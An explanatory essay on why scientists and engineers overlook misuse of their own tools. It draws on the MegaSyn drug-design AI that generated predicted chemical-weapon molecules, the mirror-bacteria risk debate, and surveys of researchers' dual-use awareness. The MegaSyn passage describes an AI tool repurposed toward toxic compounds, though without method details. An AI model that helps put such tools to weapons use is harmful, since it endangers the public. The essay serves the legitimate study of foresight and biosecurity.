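# Why experts miss the misuse of their own tools until someone asks

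## What counts as failing to foresee misuse, and how to measure it

Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new medicines, had never considered that anyone could use their software to cause harm until they were invited to speak about it at an arms-control conference, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

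A failure to foresee misuse happens when people who build or study a tool do not name a harmful use of it, although they already know enough to see it. The scientists, for example, knew a good deal about toxic molecules because their software ordinarily steered away from them. The knowledge condition excludes two similar cases. If a use depends on a discovery nobody has made yet, a toolmaker who misses it lacks knowledge that everyone else lacks too. A toolmaker who hears a misuse described and still thinks it far-fetched is disagreeing about the risk. The case that needs explaining is a person who misses the use but agrees straight away when somebody mentions it.

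### Misuse, accidents and side effects

Misuse means the deliberate use of a tool to cause harm. In an accident, the tool malfunctions or someone handles it badly, but nobody intends the harm. Other harms involve neither malice nor malfunction. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of interface designs that made products easier to use but also widened the gap between the groups the designers had studied and those they had left out.

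The same program can cause accidents, be misused, and do harm when used as intended. Software that imitates voices may garble a call to an ambulance service, which is an accident. A fraudster may use it to impersonate somebody's daughter, which is misuse. It may also put narrators out of work while performing exactly as its makers and customers wished. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) note in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked authors in 2020 to write about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". That phrase separates misuse from malfunction but doesn't cover the narrators' loss of work.

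Research or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Almost anything useful qualifies, including kitchen knives, so calling something dual-use doesn't help anyone foresee misuse unless they also specify the harmful ends.

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why deliberate acts so often lead to results that the actors did not expect. People lack knowledge, or cannot spare the time to get it. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again, or by attending to only one part of a problem. They want the intended result so badly that they do not consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require an act regardless of its consequences. And a public prediction can change people's behaviour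 so that the prediction fails. Error and immediacy of interest seem closest to the toolmaker's case, because a team that has spent years trying to cure a disease is used to looking at its software in one way.

Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, which people don't foresee, rather than "unintended" ones, which they don't want. A doctor who prescribes a drug with unpleasant side effects anticipates them without intending them. Later writers, including Merton himself, treated the two words as synonyms, and "unintended" has largely replaced "unanticipated". Do and colleagues separate them again, arguing that every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, but that people may well anticipate an unintended one. They also cite Parvin and Pollock's complaint that calling a perfectly foreseeable harm "unintended" lets people escape responsibility for it.

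Misuse adds a complication because the fraudster intends the harm and the toolmaker does not. A toolmaker who wanted the misuse would be an accomplice, so calling it "unintended" on the maker's part adds no information. Researchers need to find out whether the maker anticipated it.

### "Failure of imagination"

The usual name for this lapse is "failure of imagination", a phrase whose meaning has changed. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) distinguished it from failure of nerve, in which experts have the facts but will not accept where they lead. For example, the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print when the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible. Clarke used "failure of imagination" for cases in which "the really vital facts are still undiscovered" and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist.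 In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know the chemistry of the stars, and the spectroscope later proved him wrong. Clarke did not blame Comte for this, because he thought no one could have imagined the instrument.

Taken strictly, that does not describe the drug-discovery scientists, because everything they needed had already been discovered. A story Clarke told in a later talk fits them much better. When asked whether the telephone had any use in England, the chief engineer of the British post office replied that the country had plenty of messenger boys. He knew about the telephone but saw it only as a substitute for messengers. He was mistaken about the uses of a tool that already existed, which is roughly what people now mean by the phrase.

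The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) listed imagination first among four failures revealed by the September 2001 attacks, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. The Commission's own evidence makes that label look doubtful, because it wrote that the possibility of this deliberate misuse of airliners was "imaginable, and imagined". Aviation-security analysts described a suicide hijacking in 1999 and judged it unlikely. Military planners thought of an airliner crashing into the Pentagon but dropped the idea from an exercise, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

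Boyarskaya and colleagues applied the phrase "failure of imagination" to AI research in 2020. They cite Clarke, but use it to mean a picture of the future too limited to capture what is coming, and they conjecture that researchers often miss harms for this reason. This definition could cover nearly any harm that somebody should have foreseen. The phrase works as a slogan, but as a diagnosis it doesn't distinguish the engineer who never thought of a misuse from the analyst who thought of it, wrote it down and set it aside, even though the two need different help.

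### Where a misuse gets lost

There are three points at which a misuse can drop out, and each calls for its own remedy.

A misuse may never come to mind when an engineer thinks about a tool's dangers. In that case, a prompt helps. Here, "prompt" means a question or cue that someone puts to a person, and "instruction" means the text that a user gives to an AI model. A prompt may be a bare question, a list of known hazards or a category cue, which is the name of a class of hazards, such as "fraud" or "surveillance", that helps people search beyond their first ideas.

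Researchers may think of a misuse but see it as a concern for somebody else's work. One professor of language technology told Do and colleagues that worrying about harm made little sense for research that aims to reduce an existing problem: "it doesn't seem to apply". In the NeurIPS papers that Boyarskaya and colleagues read, some researchers called their work "academic in nature" and saw no foreseeable risk in it, and others attributed the danger to engineers who might deliberately misuse the algorithm. A longer list of misuses won't help someone who will dismiss every item on it. They need a reason to think that their particular tool changes what an attacker could do, and a trial run or an outsider's judgement may provide one.

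Some people foresee the misuse but keep quiet. Do and colleagues point to Rob Kling's book *Computerization and Controversy*, which describes how employers' power over programmers can prevent any discussion of ethical problems in a product. A programmer in that position has already thought of the hazards, so a reminder is pointless. Protection from the boss would help, as would a colleague whose job is to listen. People can also have respectable motives for silence. A chemist who worries about giving strangers ideas may say nothing unless someone offers a confidential way to say it. This worry concerns an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information.

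### Generation, recognition and the omission rate

Generation means naming hazards from memory or imagination, with no list to look at. Recognition means judging a hazard relevant once someone has shown it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, worked out a way to measure the gap between the two for people's aims in personal decisions, such as the choice of a business school. For misuse it would go like this. People write down every misuse they can think of. They then see a master list, which the researchers have prepared, and tick the items they consider relevant. Finally they match their own entries to the ticked ones. A ticked item that matches something they wrote counts as self-generated, and any other ticked item counts as recognised. Then

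omission rate = recognised items ÷ (self-generated items + recognised items)

or, in words, the share of everything a person accepts as relevant that the person did not name unaided.

Suppose an engineer names 6 misuses of a new product, then reads a longer list and accepts 14 items, including her original 6. She has recognised 8 misuses that she had not named, so her omission rate is 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. The rate was similar in the first study by Bond and colleagues, where participants generated an average of 6.0 aims themselves and recognised another 7.6, or 56% of the total.

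The number looks more solid than it is. Here is the same engineer, with the same knowledge and the same six ideas, under three ways of running the test:

| How the researchers run the test | Self-generated | Recognised | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| A longer list, from which she accepts 20 items | 6 | 14 | 70% |
| The original list, with lenient matching | 9 | 5 | 36% |

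In the last row, the researchers let one vague entry ("criminals might use it") count as a match for four separate items. Something similar happened when Bond and colleagues accepted their participants' matches at face value. One participant had paired a wish for a multicultural group of coworkers with an item about meeting senior managers. Lenient matching makes people look more thorough than they were, so Bond and colleagues think their figures understate the omissions.

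The choice of list can push the rate either way. A short list written by the engineer's own team would hide her omissions, because her colleagues probably overlooked the same things. A padded list would inflate them, especially if people tick whatever looks respectable. Including a few absurd decoys would show how readily people do this. Any misuse she named that isn't on the list is left out of the calculation unless the researchers add it, as Bond and colleagues did with popular write-ins before their second study. The rate also excludes any misuse that neither she nor the list's author thought of.

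A researcher also cannot tell from the rate why someone left out a misuse. An engineer who kept quiet about a hazard for fear of her manager may tick it once she sees it in print, and the researcher will record it as something that hadn't come to mind. If she regards a hazard as someone else's problem, she may leave it out both times, and then it does not count as an omission. Researchers need interviews to tell these cases apart.

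Still, unlike case histories, the rate can be measured without a disaster. After an attack, everyone can see which warning mattered. The 9/11 Commission quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". With a list, the engineer judges relevance herself before anything has gone wrong.

### What a method can improve

Several methods are meant to help people think of more misuses, or take the ones they think of more seriously. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight. A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to look for harmful uses or weaknesses as an adversary would. A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what general path and with what resources. AI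 developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can significantly help someone cause serious harm.

Any such method can improve the number of ideas, their coverage, their plausibility and the action taken on them. The number is the easiest to measure. Coverage is the range of kinds of misuse the ideas include, so a team that lists ten varieties of fraud has more ideas but less coverage than a team that lists one fraud, a case of stalking, an election hoax and a blackmail scheme. An idea is plausible if a real person could and would carry it out. Action means that someone changed the product, restricted access to it, told a regulator or dropped the project.

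Improvement on one measure doesn't always bring improvement on the others. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more aims when they saw category names, or when the researchers warned them that important aims were missing and challenged them to do better. The quality of the aims did not change. Bond and colleagues also treat breadth and depth as separate problems, since people may fail to consider the whole range of aims, or may consider the right range and still not name everything in it.

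Someone has to judge whether a misuse is plausible, and that person may be wrong. In 1999, analysts rated a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Anyone who had scored a red team's ideas by that reasoning would have given a low score to the kind of attack that took place on September 11, 2001.

Action is probably the hardest to get. An accessibility researcher told Do and colleagues she worried that reporting a harmful consequence without acting on it does not protect people enough. The 9/11 Commission describes a 1998 exercise in which American officials considered what they would do if terrorists turned a stolen jet against Washington, so everyone in the room had thought of the misuse. The Pentagon's officials said they could send up fighters but would have to get rules of engagement from the president and had no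 mechanism for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear resolution.

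## Cases from chemistry and biology in which someone else asked first

### MegaSyn

In 2020, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The talk was for a meeting the laboratory holds every two years, where scientists and disarmament experts discuss what new research could mean for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looked for treatments for rare and infectious diseases using MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules.

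According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, discussed the request with Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and they soon thought of a way to misuse their own tool. The organisers had only asked a question, and the idea came from what Ekins and Urbina already knew. Overnight, MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. Urbina found this "a little surreal", because it hardly differed from the company's ordinary work.

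Urbina and Ekins published a commentary about the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They tried to explain why they had never thought about misuse. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed that these applied to people who handle such things, whereas they worked on computers. They had spent decades trying to improve people's health. Nobody had trained them to think about misuse, and nothing in machine-learning research required it.

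They also admitted that even their work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not set off any alarm. So a dangerous subject does not necessarily prompt anyone to think about misuse. In those projects, the danger was what the team was fighting. Their account also combines two of the ways people overlook a misuse. This one never occurred to them, partly because they had already decided that the whole subject was other people's business.

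The published article omits the details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. The team made none of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins both felt uncomfortable about having run the program at all, and they decided not to narrow down the results further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat.

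MegaSyn was a commercial product, so the company already controlled who could use it. Its researchers said they would also restrict access to any model they offered to the public. They proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work and, as King's College London reports, more ethical training for science students, especially in computing. They also briefed the White House's science office. This was a substantial response to a conference talk, though much of it consisted of promises and advice.

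Critics thought the danger was exaggerated. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that designing a molecule on a computer is far from making a weapon. The software cannot reliably predict whether anyone could make the molecule at a reasonable cost, and many promising drug candidates fail for reasons that no model predicted. A weapon needs other properties besides toxicity, and governments that want chemical weapons already have old ones that work. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered honest chemists without stopping a determined state. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed to past weapons programmes, which repeatedly showed that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. She therefore considered regulation premature until someone showed that the software really helps.

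Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors had conceded part of this in their commentary. They had not checked whether anyone could make the molecules, and they accepted that someone trying to make a poison would still need some expertise, but they thought the remaining steps were getting easier. Ekins told Scientific American that such tools have a lot of value and he didn't want to portray them as bad, but that people should consider their "dark side". He and Urbina saw their work as a first step in drawing attention to it.

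The critics are more convincing about how plausible the misuse is, because the exercise tested only the first step towards a weapon. But their objection doesn't excuse the original lapse, and von Csefalvay even makes it look worse by calling the idea "trivial genius", something that nearly everyone in computational drug design knows. If that is true, two specialists had the knowledge for years and never applied it. It may not be quite true, because an idea easily looks obvious a month after a journal has printed it, and his remark doesn't show how many chemists would have named the misuse before then.

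### Mirror life

The second case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but life almost always uses only one. Proteins, for instance, consist of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day meeting in Northern Virginia in February 2019, where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists thought up bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who attended. The idea appealed because mirror cells might shed light on the origin of life and might make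 drugs that the body would not attack.

The NSF then funded a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Published figures for the grant differ. Dillon's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* reports that the University of California San Diego, which led the project, announced $4 million over four years. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $2,814,014 to San Diego for September 2019 to August 2023, which would explain the $3 million figure. The $4 million may include money for the four partner institutions, but Dillon and Grantome give the same award number and neither breaks down the total.

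The team's grant summary promised to "assess the risks and rewards of mirror life" and to look for gaps in the ethical, legal and environmental rules, but that promise named no specific risks. San Diego also announced a bioethics panel under the sociologist John Evans. When Adamala and her colleagues talked to biosecurity experts about the project, the experts asked whether they had considered what would happen if the cell got out or infected a human. They hadn't, according to *Scientists fear microscopic 'mirror life' could wipe out humanity* (2025). Adamala has said that she and her colleagues first thought they could answer people's questions, then slowly realized over several months that they could not.

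Other people had been worrying separately. Around 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, the year of the workshop, it began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study such questions. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists in the same hope, but none of them could reassure Relman. By late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala, was trying to prove the fear wrong.

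They failed, and in December 2024 more than 30 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that viruses, predators and immune systems mostly recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and so might not recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then multiply in people, animals, plants and the wider environment with little to stop it. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that they recommended nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala did not renew her grant.

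The main fear about mirror bacteria was accident or release, not misuse. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass cited laboratory breaches and uncontrolled spread when explaining why they had changed their minds. Esvelt also worried that somebody might turn such an organism into a weapon. Still, the case concerns how scientists overlook hazards in general, and it is evidence about misuse only if people overlook hazards and misuse for similar reasons.

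### Knowledge split between fields

Ekins and Urbina had everything they needed inside one company, but the knowledge needed to see the risks of mirror life was spread across several fields. Glass told Ornes that chemists did not know how far synthetic biologists had got in building cells from scratch, while biologists did not realize chemists could make such large mirror molecules. The 2019 workshop included ethicists but, as Glass remembers it, no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Adamala had assumed that the immune system would find some way to detect any invader. She has since said that she didn't know how much the immune system depends on the handedness of molecules.

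The people who did know that had no reason to apply it to mirror cells. Adamala recalls that experts in biosafety, immunology and ecology thought of a mirror cell as science fiction. Relman found that each specialist he consulted was unfamiliar with some part of the argument. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first dismissed the idea even after hearing all of it. He reasoned in 2024 that the body can make antibodies against any shape, so it should be able to handle a mirror image. He became worried only when he thought about the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes any antibodies.

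Strictly speaking, then, Adamala does not fit the definition of someone who misses a hazard despite knowing enough to see it. She knew enough to ask what a new bacterium would do inside a person, though answering that question required immunology. A list of standard questions might have prompted her to ask, but she could then have reassured herself that the immune system would cope, and only someone from another field could have told her that this was doubtful.

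The researchers who hoped to build mirror bacteria already knew some of the facts behind the hazard. They knew that mirror drugs might escape the body's defences, and that viruses would probably not infect mirror bacteria in an industrial vat. Like the drug designers, they thought of these properties as benefits. Adamala told Scientific American that the practical uses which had attracted researchers to the field "are the reasons we're terrified of it now".

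Two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, had described the hazard in 1992, 27 years before the NSF workshop. A team at the Scripps Research Institute had made an enzyme in both its natural and mirror forms, and the two chemists replied that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. McCarty and Moorhouse quote their advice that anyone hoping to build it should "consider these matters in detail before getting started". According to Relman, synthetic biologists did not take such warnings seriously because a mirror microbe seemed so remote. Researchers could miss a warning in a journal's letters, but Adamala had to reply to people who were waiting for an answer.

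### The dispute in 2026

The drug designers saw the potential for misuse almost as soon as they were asked about it, but scientists took much longer to accept that mirror life might be dangerous. "At first I thought, This can't be real," Glass said of a visit in early 2024 from Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy. Some scientists still think the danger is slight or unproven. If they are right, the people at the workshop missed a question with a reassuring answer, which is much less serious than missing a catastrophe.

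Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, is the best-known objector. In 2024 he argued that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He compared stopping the research to banning the transistor over worries about cybercrime 30 years later. In 2026 he told Ornes that the threat was about number 382 on his list of possible harms to the human race, although he wanted people to keep studying it. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the immunology. He points out in *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* (BBC Science Focus) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies.

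In May 2026, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues gave mathematical support to Ellington's point about survival in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*. They modelled natural and mirror microbes competing for food, some of which only one kind could use. The mirror microbes generally did badly, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them and they must compete with established organisms for the rest. In the first version, the researchers concluded that mirror life was "highly unlikely" to establish itself widely. By June, they had softened this in a revised abstract to say that it "might face severe limitations".

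In July several scientists behind the original warning, including Relman and Esvelt, replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They objected that many of the models give natural and mirror bacteria the same death rate, which leaves out the main worry that natural enemies would kill ordinary bacteria and spare the mirror ones. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues added a predator that ate only natural microbes, the mirror microbes could invade. The outcome depends on whether a lower death rate makes up for a poorer diet, and the critics expect that to vary with the bacterium and the environment.

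The reply seems right that the models' reassuring result depends heavily on an assumption about how bacteria die. But it cannot settle what would happen outside a model, and nobody can test that directly without making the organism everyone is worried about. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants to gather indirect evidence. The grants are for experiments on narrower questions, such as whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria, that don't bring anyone closer to building one.

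A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several funders have ruled out paying for such work. Raising the question has not brought scientists to agree on a ban. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll at one meeting in which 27% of participants wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed this and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

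### Scientists who raised the alarm themselves

Scientists are sometimes the first to ask how their own work could cause harm. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to put genetic material from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Geneticists worried about what would happen if a microbe with dangerous new traits escaped from a laboratory. They accepted restrictions on their work, including a pause until they had safety guidelines, and met in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to debate the rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

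Asilomar is now seen as a model of scientific self-government, a view the historian Luis Campos thinks is partly nostalgia. Scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves, and Nobel laureates argued on both sides. But by Campos's account, the meeting did not start to set guidelines until the lawyers, who were outsiders, brought up liability.

Esvelt's earlier career is another counterexample. In 2013 he pioneered a way to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a whole wild population. It might, for example, make mosquitoes resistant to the malaria parasite. Almost immediately he argued against using the invention for profit until there were proper safeguards, and in 2016 he asked publicly whether anyone has the right to run an experiment whose failure would affect the whole world. His group now works on gene drives that stay in one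 area.

These cases show that inventors sometimes see the dangers of their own work. The kind of danger does not seem to fully explain when they do. It takes less imagination to see that a gene designed to spread through a population might spread too far than to see that a stranger might use a method for designing medicines for the opposite purpose. But a mirror bacterium would also multiply and spread, and a roomful of specialists in 2019 seem to have missed that.

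Some experts may be more likely than others to notice how their tools could be misused. But even Esvelt, who says he often thinks about the security risks of self-sustaining engineered organisms, began reading about mirror life only after someone at Open Philanthropy suggested the subject and the organisation began to fund him.

Both counterexamples also concern escape or unwanted spread, so they show that scientists can foresee accidents without help, but not how often they foresee misuse. Of the four cases, only MegaSyn is directly about misuse.

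### The limits of case evidence

All four cases are well known because they turned out to be interesting. Choosing from such cases after the fact leaves out chemists who thought of a misuse themselves and quickly dealt with it, outsiders whose awkward questions got good answers, and misuses that nobody has thought of yet.

The main witnesses, moreover, are people who changed their minds. Only the MegaSyn team can say what had occurred to them before the invitation, and they were writing to alert their colleagues, which admitting their own naivety helped them do. They may well have been truthful, but people who have had a fright tend to remember themselves as more innocent than they were. Even basic facts change in the retelling. Ornes reports that about 30 people attended the NSF workshop in 2019. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* dates the workshop to 2018 and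 quotes Glass's recollection of 80 or 90 people in the room, none of whom thought mirror cells were a bad idea. Documents from the time are safer evidence. The grant summary promised to assess the risks, which shows that its team had given some thought to danger, although the later story is that nobody had.

We also cannot know what would have happened if no outsider had asked. The bioethics panel might have raised the question of infection in its second year. Urbina might have thought of the misuse while working on a later project.

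The greatest difficulty with these stories is that nobody knows how many teams were in a position to overlook something. Suppose 500 teams have tools that could do serious harm, and 480 of them think of the main misuse unaided. Outsiders happen to question two of the other 20, who are shocked and each publish an account. If instead only 20 teams had thought of the misuse, and outsiders had happened to question two of the other 480, readers would see the same two articles, although the share of teams that missed the misuse would be 96% rather than 4%.

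If the MegaSyn researchers' account is accurate, even this single case shows that competent specialists can have all the knowledge a misuse requires and go for years without thinking of it. In their commentary, they asked how many of the hundreds of companies using AI to design drugs had even considered misuse, and admitted that they did not know. Finding out how common this blind spot is would require a survey of researchers who have never had such a scare.

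## How often researchers think about misuse unasked, and the reasons they give

The closest thing to such a survey comes from biology. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one prestigious American university who alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. (Relman is the microbiologist whom Esvelt consulted about mirror life.) They wrote to 347 people in early 2022, and 183 (53%) replied. Removing those who rushed or failed attention checks left 127 participants.

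Most participants answered questions about one of three randomly assigned risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material from the lab, or the release of information that others could misuse. After seeing a definition and an example of their risk, they said how often they considered it in their own lab and how often a typical scientist in their research community should. The table shows how many met the standard they set for others.

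| Risk | Faculty | Students, postdocs and staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 25 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 2 of 31 |
| Release of dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 8 of 28 |

Most of the students, postdocs and staff said they had "never or almost never" considered deliberate misuse in connection with their lab. Only 13% of participants had attended any training on misuse, compared with 70% for accidents.

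These were very small groups at a single university, and nearly everyone worked with fairly low-risk organisms. When Greene and colleagues asked how much harm a lab could do if its members were careless, 71 of 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount of harm". A yeast geneticist who never thinks about terrorists may have her priorities right. But almost all participants agreed that a typical colleague should consider each risk at least once a year, an undemanding standard. Seeing an example of misuse may have led them to set it slightly higher than they otherwise would have.

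### Older evidence from the life sciences

Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, who study the control of biological weapons, held seminars with life scientists in British universities in the 2000s. Greene and colleagues cite the pair's 2005 report, along with later work, as evidence that many life scientists have never considered how anyone could misuse their research. Many also resist seeing their own work as dual-use. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports that research in at least eight countries, including Argentina, Kenya and Ukraine, found that practising life scientists knew little about the dual-use threats from their work or about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Seminars are better for learning what scientists say about misuse once someone mentions it than for measuring how many think of it on their own, because the discussion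 itself raises the subject.

Awareness of misuse seems to depend on what a scientist handles. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions in Switzerland in which scientists who worked with harmful agents, such as influenza virus, said they regularly talked about security and considered it when designing experiments. Some synthetic biologists were also alert to misuse. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their colleagues and students, and even among biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their university courses had left out misuse, even when they covered biosafety and research integrity. Handling a dangerous virus may matter more than studying it, since MegaSyn's makers worked on Ebola at their computers without thinking of misuse.

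The largest survey is hard to interpret because most of the scientists invited did not reply. In 2007 the US National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 of the association's life scientists to fill in a web questionnaire, and 1,570 (15.7%) did. If half of those who replied had thought about misuse, the share among all 10,000 could be anything from 8% to 92%, depending on the other 8,430. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*, Ronald Atlas, who presented the findings, acknowledged that the low response rate limited what anyone could conclude.

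Atlas also said that some respondents had already changed their research because of dual-use concerns, though no rules required it. So some scientists think of misuse unprompted and act on it, though such scientists are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire on the subject. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) adds that respondents seemed to favour oversight run by scientists, but needed clearer guidance on which research was a concern and what to do about it.

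Journal editors were not much better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had reviewed papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

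Scientists who never think about misuse may simply do work that carries little risk of it. After 2001, the United States increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars, much of it for the sort of work most likely to cause concern. Yet *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that reviewers then identified very few worrying studies, and that people kept citing the same handful of experiments. Dangerous studies may be rare, or the reviewers, like the scientists, may have missed some.

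### Biological AI tools released with safeguards

For AI tools used in biology, including drug-design programs like MegaSyn, researchers have counted precautions instead of asking developers what they had considered. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI found roughly 34,000 papers in academic databases and used language models to pick out those that introduced a relevant model and to extract the details. Its staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand.

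Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, such as filters on harmful outputs, limits on who could use the model, or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before release. Leading general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, made up more than half of the models with safeguards. About 95% of these general-purpose models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the others. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of about 360 models. The share has apparently changed little, although the earlier count focused on recent models that were especially capable, large or influential.

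Developers who released a tool without safeguards may still have thought about misuse. They may have decided that a program for predicting how well a drug dissolves needed no safeguards, or taken a precaution that their paper does not mention. Epoch AI's staff also checked every safeguard that the software found, but not most of the papers in which it found none, so any remaining errors would tend to make the figure too low.

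Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of model. Universities produce most of the specialised biological models, and their researchers presumably know more biology than most people at a language-model company. But the companies have safety staff, face public scrutiny, and usually run their models on their own servers, where they can filter the answers. A university lab that posts its code online loses control of it.

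### What computer scientists say when asked

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, for 30 to 45 minutes each, about whether they think about the unintended consequences of their research, including misuse, bias and other side effects. They read the web pages and publications of researchers at 10 research-intensive North American universities to find people whose applied work had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. They chose participants from a mix of fields, from robotics to security, and half were professors while the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. All had some experience of industry.

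All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Eighteen described at least one occasion when their own research had had such consequences, so they did not lack experience of the problem. They tended to think about them when a form, such as a grant application, required it, or after something had already happened. One doctoral student changed her research topic partly because Reddit commenters who had seen a video of her project raised something she had not considered.

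Do and colleagues describe four ways in which researchers deflected responsibility, mostly without meaning to. One was to rely on other people, as some researchers did. One interviewee described colleagues who do the research and "let policymakers or someone else think" about its wider effects. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors believed ethics courses had prepared the students to spot them.

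Others relied on their university's ethics board. These boards protect study participants, and the American rules that govern them specifically exclude a project's effects on society from review. One interviewee still thought the board eliminated "most of the foreseeable negative effects" of research.

Many researchers trusted their own good motives, although most people whose tools have been misused didn't intend harm either. One researcher said, "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful."

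Finally, they doubted that their work would have enough impact to matter. One language technology researcher thought anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale probably wouldn't have used his team's model. Nearly all the interviewees expected any harm to come from later work that built on theirs. None could say at what stage a project would need a closer look.

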